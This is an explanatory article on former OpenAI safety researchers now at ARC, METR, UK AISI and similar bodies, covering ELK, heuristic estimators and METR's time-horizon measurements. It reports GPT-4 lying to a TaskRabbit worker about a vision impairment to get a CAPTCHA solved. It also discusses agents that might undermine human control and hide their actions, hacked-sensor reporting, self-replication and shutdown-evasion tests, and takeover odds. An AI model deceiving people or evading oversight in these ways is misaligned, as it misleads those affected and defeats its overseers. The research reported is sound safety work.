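# Former OpenAI researchers in AI safety nonprofits and government institutes

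## Who left OpenAI for nonprofits and government

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, has employed people to research the dangers of advanced AI since its early days. Many of them have left since about 2020. Some started rival companies, while others went to nonprofits or government institutes that test AI models, forecast AI development, draft audit standards or work on theory. The best known of the second group are Paul Christiano, Beth Barnes, Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage.

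### What OpenAI was for, and why safety researchers joined

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit research company that would try to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Altman had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The founders also warned that human-level AI could do enormous damage if built or used incorrectly. In the copy of the post that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, put on the Future of Life Institute's website the same day, they want AI as evenly distributed "as is possible safely"; the version on OpenAI's site now reads "as possible", without "safely".

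OpenAI's later Charter is more open about competition. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and raises the concern that the final stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI therefore promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter also says that OpenAI must itself be at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The people who later left for nonprofits in effect bet that this was wrong, or at least that one more person would do more good outside the company than inside it.

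For a while, though, OpenAI looked like the right place to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The company was building frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and alignment researchers wanted real systems to try their ideas on. Christiano told TIME that his natural strength was theory, but he spent four years on experiments, largely because experimental work on alignment was so undeveloped and he could help get it started at OpenAI. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) there. In this method, people rank a model's answers by how helpful they are, and the model learns to produce answers that it predicts people will rate highly. His team tried RLHF first on simulated robots and games, then on language models.

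Barnes worked on a harder version of the same problem, which was how a person can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. One proposal is to have two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, who hired Barnes into OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours that she tested it with people in place of the AIs. Two debaters argued over the answer to a physics problem before a judge who had not seen the background. Barnes repeatedly found and fixed flaws in the rules until she found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated, false argument whose error neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could answer that a real flaw would be easy to point to. Irving says the field still has no good solution.

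Kokotajlo's reason for being at OpenAI had more to do with policy. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the plan in 2022 was to run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) for long-term risks, get companies to commit voluntarily to a response if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and then use the results as a template for law. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, he called it "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan.

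All of this stems from a worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Christiano describes an extreme version in lectures he published with Wiblin in late 2026. After an AI takeover, he says, AI systems would be in charge as humans are today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person against the US military. He puts the odds at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He says no quantitative model or reference class supports any such number, so it is best read as a measure of how worried he is. Goldman reports that in 2024 the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the safety community was overhyping the threat and that AGI was still decades away.

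### The departures

The first large group left around the turn of 2021, and many of its members founded Anthropic. Christiano left at about the same time, and that April he announced that he was working full-time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new nonprofit (*Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano 2021). He told TIME that he left mainly because he wanted to go back to theory. He also had less reason to stay because some of the colleagues he worked with had left for Anthropic. To a lesser extent, he was motivated by policy, since he thought that AI companies would need outside pressure to adopt responsible policies and that it would help to have people whom nobody saw as "lab partisans".

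Over the next three years people left one at a time. Barnes started a team inside ARC, called ARC Evals, to test what AI models can do. It later became a separate nonprofit, METR, whose page on its former adviser, *Paul Christiano*, confirms that ARC incubated it. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she had also checked OpenAI's code-writing models for misalignment before their release, which is similar to what METR does now. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on RLHF and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), joined ARC as a researcher. Jade Leung was at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*, and rose to lead its governance work. According to UKTN (2025), she joined the British government in October 2023, a month before the launch of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where she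 is now chief technology officer. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

The departures of 2024 were angrier. Kokotajlo quit in April. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, and Jan Leike resigned in May. They had run the "superalignment" team together, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that his disagreement with the leadership over priorities had reached a breaking point. OpenAI dissolved the team. Brundage left in October after seven years as a policy researcher and adviser on preparing for AGI. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his conclusion that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". In January 2026 he launched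 a nonprofit, AVERI, to promote outside audits.

Irving fits none of these waves. He spent two years at OpenAI, moved to Google DeepMind, and went into government only in 2024. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he made the move because technical progress on safety was too slow compared with progress in AI, and because very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. All but one of the people he consulted thought the government job was the better choice, though he doesn't say who they were, and friends in AI safety might well lean that way. He also says, more plainly than people who stay in industry usually do, that safety work inside a company improves safety but also speeds up AI progress overall. He thought this trade-off was often worth making, but found it uncomfortable day to day.

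### Kokotajlo's count of August 2024

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. That is a loss of about 47%, hence the "nearly half" in the headline.

The figure is an insider's estimate, which Kokotajlo gave four months after leaving OpenAI, when he still had friends on the safety staff. The article doesn't define who counted as working on AGI safety, but it names eight people who had left besides Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo. If all eleven belong in his count of fourteen, they are decent support for the rough size of the loss. The exact share is less certain, since counting three fewer or three more departures would change it to 37% or 57%. Some of the superalignment staff had also moved to other OpenAI teams where they could continue similar projects.

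OpenAI did not respond before publication. A day later, Fortune added a statement from a spokesperson, who said the company was proud of its record of building "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. As Fortune reported the statement, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed the number.

Kokotajlo attributed the departures to people "individually giving up", without any coordination, as OpenAI turned towards products. He described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI risk, and said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say over what was fit to publish. He added that he could not speak for everyone who had left. Some of those who left stayed in industry, including Leike and OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, who both went to Anthropic.

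### The roster

| Person | At OpenAI | Afterwards | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2017–2021; led alignment research | Founded ARC in 2021 and runs it now; head of safety at the US government's AI institute 2024–2026, still an adviser there | Christiano and Wiblin; TIME |
| Beth Barnes | Safety targets, oversight experiments, tests of code models | Founder and chief executive of METR | METR |
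| Jacob Hilton | RLHF, scaling laws, interpretability | Researcher at ARC | ARC and MATS profiles |
| Jade Leung | 2021–2023; governance lead | British government since October 2023; chief technology officer of UK AISI | National Technology News; UKTN |
| Geoffrey Irving | Two years; led the Reflection Team | Google DeepMind; UK AISI from April 2024; by August 2026 at Resolution, an alignment research organisation he cofounded | Irving; 80,000 Hours |
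| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2022 to April 2024; governance researcher | Leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit | Goldman for the OpenAI years |
| Miles Brundage | Seven years, to October 2024; policy research | Founded AVERI, January 2026 | Kahn |

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Wiblin calls Christiano its former head of safety, but Christiano uses the title "technical lead" on his website. MATS, a research training programme, lists Hilton as executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in its profile *Jacob Hilton*, but ARC now gives that title to Christiano. Leung has a second job, which the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* describes as helping the country "unlock the benefits" of AI and prepare for its effects.

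There has also been movement back to OpenAI. In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the Foundation's safety and security committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he also joined the company's board, but according to the Foundation's more precise notice, he is a nonvoting observer on that board.

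### The other leavers, and the question they raise

Former OpenAI staff have also founded AI companies. Dario Amodei and colleagues started Anthropic in 2021, Ilya Sutskever cofounded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. All three companies compete with OpenAI for researchers, computing power and investors' money.

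By starting new AI companies, OpenAI's alumni may have worsened the race effect, the pressure that an added competitor puts on AI companies to build or release faster. OpenAI's Charter described this danger. Does the work of alumni who joined nonprofits and governments offset the pressure from the new companies?

Answering that means comparing, for both sides, what happened with what would have happened without the person or organisation. If other well-funded rivals would have appeared anyway, Anthropic's founders added less to the race than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. The same reasoning applies to the nonprofits. When TIME asked Christiano whether ARC owed its early evaluations for OpenAI and Anthropic to his personal ties, he replied that the case for such tests was strong enough that the companies were keen anyway, and that knowing people there had made it "particularly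 easy". If so, somebody else would probably have run the tests, perhaps later or with worse access. These researchers would also have affected the race if they had stayed at OpenAI, as Irving's remark about safety work speeding up AI implies. Wiblin credits RLHF, the great success of Christiano's years there, with making ChatGPT possible.

A list of alumni also shows little about who did the work. ARC has five full-time researchers, and Christiano and Hilton are two of them, so it is fair to treat its results as largely theirs. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), by contrast, reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and its leaders include a research director from Oxford and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. AVERI set out to raise enough for a staff of 14. These bodies employ many people who never worked at OpenAI.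 When UK AISI finds a dangerous weakness in a model before release, those people probably deserve most of the credit, even if Leung and Irving helped decide where to look.

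## The Alignment Research Center and its search for a theory of alignment

Most of ARC's work stems from a weakness in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the training method that Christiano helped invent at OpenAI. People can only reward behaviour they can judge, so ARC looks for training methods that would still work when people can't judge the behaviour. Since its evaluation team left to become METR, ARC has worked mostly on theory.

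### How RLHF works

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those preferences into a training signal. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluently. They have it answer the same prompt twice, ask a person to pick the better answer, and repeat this many thousands of times.

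They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the picks by giving each answer a score. The usual assumption is that if answer A scores d points more than answer B, a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A tie means 50%, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read.

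In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without it, the language model tends to end up writing strange text that the reward model overrates.

People still argue about whether RLHF did more for safety or for commercial AI. ARC took up a technical weakness in the method, which comes from its reliance on human comparisons. If a person can't see that a proof contains an error, the reward model learns to score the flawed proof as highly as a correct one. Barnes's debate experiments at OpenAI were meant to help the judge, but a dishonest debater could still win.

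The same weakness matters more once AI systems act in the world instead of only answering questions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide what they did. He thinks recent incidents show that this is more than theoretical. Developers can penalise the bad behaviour they catch, but a model may then get better at not being caught.

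### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond and has so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI can run it. The AI contains a predictor, which takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI tries many sequences on the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. If a sequence ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a hacked camera, the footage still looks perfect, so people would give it the top rating.

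In some sense the predictor "knows" about the hacked camera, since otherwise it could not have predicted the footage correctly. An obvious way to get at that knowledge is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People could train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and they can see everything that happens, and hope that it stays honest in hard cases.

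Two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports where it is. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that instead. In the easy cases, what people believe is true, so both reporters give identical answers and have the same training loss (the error that training tries to reduce). Once a stronger AI runs the vault and the footage misleads people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

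Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a plain-language account of the puzzle, compares whether training produces the honest reporter or the human simulator to a coin flip. The odds of getting the honest reporter may be worse than that, because if the people who label the easy cases ever make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores better.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on installing sensors faster than an AI finds ways around them. They also considered richer training data and penalties meant to favour honest reporters, and found a way for each to fail. This follows ARC's usual process, in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any consistent story, however unlikely, in which it goes wrong. One such story is enough to reject the method. ARC acknowledges on its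 website that this approach could rule out methods that would work well on realistic models.

ARC also ran a prize competition on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a "reporter" to say what an AI model knows. *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to the idea of rewarding reporters that react to what is really happening. For example, a diamond might be safe in one world and stolen in another, where a hacked camera shows the same picture. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the camera would, must give the same answer in both worlds, while a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, can tell them apart.

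The 2021 report expressed optimism that a year of work would bring either significant progress towards a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Nearly five years later, there is no solution. In a comment under his *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says he has some ideas about how to refer to the diamond itself, as the cause of what the cameras show, but calls them "far from a complete story".

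### Guesses that an argument can overturn

ARC then took up the more basic question of what it would mean to explain a network's behaviour. If people could fully explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera, they might notice when the forecast has an unusual cause, such as a hacked camera. A mathematical proof would be the ideal explanation, but proofs about large networks are infeasible, so Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for something weaker in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

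Their starting point is a habit that mathematicians already have. When mathematicians know the chance of A and the chance of B but nothing about how the two are related, they assume independence and multiply the chances until somebody finds a connection. Twin primes, for example, are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, a random number is prime with probability 1/ln(10,000), or about 0.11. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability of about 0.012, so the hundred numbers from 10,000 to 10,100 should contain about one pair. They contain four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. Some of that gap is luck, and some comes from structure that the estimate missed, since if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

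The same reasoning fails completely for x and x + 1. It again predicts about one pair of primes per hundred numbers, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so there are no such pairs above 2. Christiano and colleagues therefore want a "heuristic estimator", a program that returns a best guess given a question and a set of arguments. It should revise that guess when given a new argument, like the one about even numbers. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimates should add up like ordinary averages and be consistent with proofs, and irrelevant arguments should not change them. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

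### The 2024 test on language models

ARC first tested these ideas on rare outputs. A model that behaves well in a million tests may still do something terrible on one input in a billion, and an attacker who finds that input can use it repeatedly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether the probability of such an output can be estimated without observing one.

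They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled Spanish. The "rare event" was harmless. It occurred when the model picked one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. For each model and kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the tokens' true frequencies, then chose 256 tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could then run the model only 65,536 times, too few to see most of these tokens even once. The frequencies used as the truth are imprecise at the bottom of the range, since an event with a chance of one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion tries.

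Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the token likely, run the model on those inputs, and correct the estimate for the biased selection. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, is closer to ARC's theory. It records the model's internal activations on random inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, some of which may produce the rare token.

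Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling generally did better than the methods based on activations. The result was disappointing for ARC's programme, although Wu and Hilton give a sensible reason to continue. Importance sampling works only if the search finds a bad input, so it adds little to adversarial training, in which developers already look for bad inputs and train on them. A method based on activations might still work when the search fails.

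*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies a likely source of error in the independence step, which is that removing the correlation between two quantities does not make them independent. For instance, a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square but determines it completely. If a model's activations are related in this way, the recombined records will be biased.

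### What ARC has proved since 2025

In 2025 ARC adopted a clearer goal of beating random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates this with a catastrophe detector that goes off only when three conditions hold at once. Suppose each condition has a one-in-a-million chance of holding, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then 10^(−18). Finding this by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes around three million.

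ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that every type of network has an estimation method that, given a short enough explanation of the network's structure, is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. The explanation could be as long as the network itself, and humans might be unable to read it. ARC also requires the method to be "mechanistic", a word it has not managed to define formally. Roughly, the method must never assume that a network will behave on untested inputs as it did on tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, the estimate from sampling is that it probably always outputs 1. A mechanistic method records those hundred results but leaves its estimate for other inputs unchanged until there is a reason to revise it. This rule is sensible for a network that may behave well only when it is being tested.

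The first version of the conjecture was flawed because an "explanation" could just state the answer. ARC now requires the estimator to handle randomly chosen questions about the network, so memorising one number doesn't help.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove a case of this. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights here are random, so the network is untrained. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and estimates how activations are distributed in each layer, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and relationships among three or more neurons, but ignores everything beyond a chosen limit, which again applies the presumption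 of independence.

For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster, if the network is wide enough and ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the algorithm also works in tests with the activation functions engineers normally use.

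In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate setting did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. The current code spends most of its time on small extra steps, which the team thinks better engineering could fix.

The results on rare events are the most encouraging for safety. Wu and colleagues compared their algorithm with 5,695 random samples, which take about the same amount of computation. Sampling is worse than guessing that the probability is zero for events rarer than one in 5,695, but the algorithm was still within about 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than that. They also successfully used the algorithm to train a tiny network to imitate another one, though it was slightly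 less efficient than ordinary training.

ARC has similar results for a few problems in pure mathematics, such as estimating how often a random logical formula comes out true. It doesn't have a full explanation of a trained network, which is the case that matters for safety. In a random network, the complicated relationships among many neurons are small enough to ignore safely, but training can make them the largest ones. *Competing with sampling* reports partial progress on networks with a single very wide hidden layer, where only the layer after it is trained. Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the very small models in the AlgZoo collection would be a huge milestone.

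*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives the personal views of a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also describes gaps in the rest of the plan. ARC hopes to record structure in a model as it appears during training, use those records to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. But he says ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem about recording structure, and that continued failure to find one it does understand would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent very little time on messy real-world inputs, and he thinks the most neglected part of the plan is deciding what to align a model to. ARC originally hoped to detect when a model looks good for the wrong reasons, but that work is mostly on hold because nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

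### A backup plan, and whether it can arrive in time

ARC has always been small. An old wiki entry, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, lists three researchers and one person in operations. ARC paused hiring for its theory team in January 2024. The 2026 paper on random networks has six authors, all at ARC. Christiano, now executive director again, expects ARC to grow quickly. Hilton remains vice-president of research.

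In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano presents ARC as the most promising single backup plan in case ordinary methods fail. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before then, and thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. With a 10% chance of success, that reduction implies that success would remove at most about a fifth of the risk on average, after allowing for the chance that others would have solved the problem anyway. These are guesses by the person who runs ARC, in a post that is also a recruitment pitch, but they are modest.

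The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found explanations for surprising results in their fields. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds.

The main objection is that the theory will come too late, or will never work on real models. ARC took from 2021 to 2026 to get from the diamond to networks with random weights. Christiano himself thinks AI research could be fully automated in anywhere from several months to several years, and that superintelligence could follow within six months. On that schedule, a programme that can't yet explain AlgZoo looks to have no hope of finishing in time.

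Christiano replies that ARC doesn't have to finish before problems start. If present methods fail, he expects governments and companies to secure months or years of delay, probably not decades, and to focus mostly on emergencies. AI systems will help with research by then, but he expects their work on unfamiliar problems to be hard to trust quickly. A plan that people have already worked out would therefore be very valuable. He also wants to automate as much of ARC's own research as possible, and is hiring someone to lead this.

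He says that ARC is prepared to drop any method whose computation grows faster than that of training. He thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months if its bet is wrong. This answers the objection that the work will come too late better than the objection that it will never succeed. Preparing early takes few resources, and incomplete preparation can still be useful. The case that the methods will scale depends mostly on the history of mathematics, and in Wu and Hilton's test on small language models, ARC's kind of method did worse than a search for bad inputs.

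A more technical version of the worry comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide their workings in the same way, no analysis of the finished network would help. ARC's answer is to build the explanation during training, before anything can be hidden. *Competing with sampling* expresses the hope that this would take no more compute than the training run, so that a safe model would need at most twice as much compute as an unsafe one.

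Even in the 70–80% of cases where existing methods could work in principle, Christiano thinks an AI takeover is fairly likely because companies apply the methods badly. He concedes to critics who would rather improve those methods that this is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

Even if ARC succeeded completely, part of the diamond problem would remain open. Christiano says that ARC's estimator would never report that a model is trying to take over. People could use it to estimate how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated, and he expects that estimate to rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins. If the takeover were good enough to fool the investigators too, the estimate would stay low, just as the human simulator would keep reporting that the diamond was safe.

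## METR and the measurement of what AI can do alone

After leaving OpenAI in 2022, Beth Barnes led a team at ARC that later became METR. Its work was more practical than that of ARC's theorists. The team gave AI models tools and tasks and observed how far they got without help. People debating the speed of AI progress often cite METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

### The GPT-4 test

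Barnes's team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and tested Anthropic's Claude at about the same time. The team wanted to know whether a model could keep itself running on its own by earning money, renting servers, copying itself onto them and evading shutdown. The researchers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. According to the system card (safety report) OpenAI published with the model, the versions of GPT-4 they tested were ineffective at keeping themselves running in this way.

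GPT-4 did manage some individual steps. In the best-known example, it asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Retellings often leave out that the researchers gave GPT-4 hints and carried out some of the steps.

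The team never had the final version of GPT-4 and couldn't train the model for the task, and either limitation might have changed the result. Barnes told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that the team had tried to predict how often the public would get GPT-4 to do things the testers had thought impossible. There were fewer such surprises than they expected, which is some evidence that they had measured the model's abilities well. She also said that nobody had a systematic way to rule out that some untried trick would work much better.

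The team left ARC in 2023 and took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that December. METR lists 15 evaluations of models or groups of models between March 2023 and September 2026. It did three of them, all on Chinese models, without any company's involvement.

Barnes also told Filan how the team designs a test. It starts with a scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe, works out what the AI would have to do, and turns that into tasks the team can run repeatedly. Each step makes the test less realistic. The task that best represents the real danger might take several weeks and tens of thousands of dollars of computing, and testers can't let a model commit actual crimes. METR therefore relies on many shorter tasks.

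### How the time horizon works

Early tests mostly showed whether a model had passed some danger line, but not how quickly models were approaching it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure that could show this, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, and the model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

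METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest around 30 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks while being timed, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours.) If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

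The model then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, with a computer and software tools. Each attempt either passes or fails. METR assumes that the chance of success, p, falls with the human time t along a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half. METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one problem don't count as twenty separate problems.

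A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

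### Why the 80% horizon is far shorter

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, (1/4)^(1/β) is about 3/16 and β is about 0.83. This shallow curve predicts 91% success on one-hour tasks and 64% on eight-hour tasks, and it reaches 99% only for tasks under four minutes.

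That last figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the estimate. People also read different values for the 80% figure off the chart. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts it at four hours for the same model, which would make β exactly 1.

The success rate that matters depends on how the AI is used. An employer who wants to leave an AI unsupervised needs a high success rate, but 50% is enough for an attacker who can try ten times and only has to succeed once.

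### The trend

METR first reported in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated. The doubling times below are in days, with confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
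| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

The enlarged set's figure for 2019 onwards reuses the old estimates for models from before 2023. The choice of period greatly changes the growth rate. Doubling every 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, while doubling every 89 days means about 17 times. Both task sets show faster growth in recent years, but part of the difference between them comes from new estimates for the same models. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%.

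In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting. A penalty on β² had made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The doubling times in the table predate this correction. Since the horizon grew about 90-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% would lengthen the doubling times by only about 5%.

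*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside check posted on the forum LessWrong, also found the trend more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty in the human completion times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. The reanalysis could not show whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the trend too.

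Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others, even if the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, so the models that followed it had the easier increase ahead of them, which probably explains some of the rapid growth after 2023.

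### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. Its enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that, as a result, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

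The fitted curve also gives odd results near the edge of the range the tasks can measure. When METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better. A logistic curve gives failure on very easy tasks a probability near zero, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cuts the same model's horizon to about seven hours, mostly because it did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on.

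Errors in the human times may make the horizons too high or too low. METR probably overestimated length most for the tasks it lists as longest, and a rough correction for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28–47%. Opus 4.6 still seems to have been far ahead of GPT-4, but the 12-hour figure seems too uncertain to treat as a measurement. METR now warns on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

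Longer tasks would help, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many good programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

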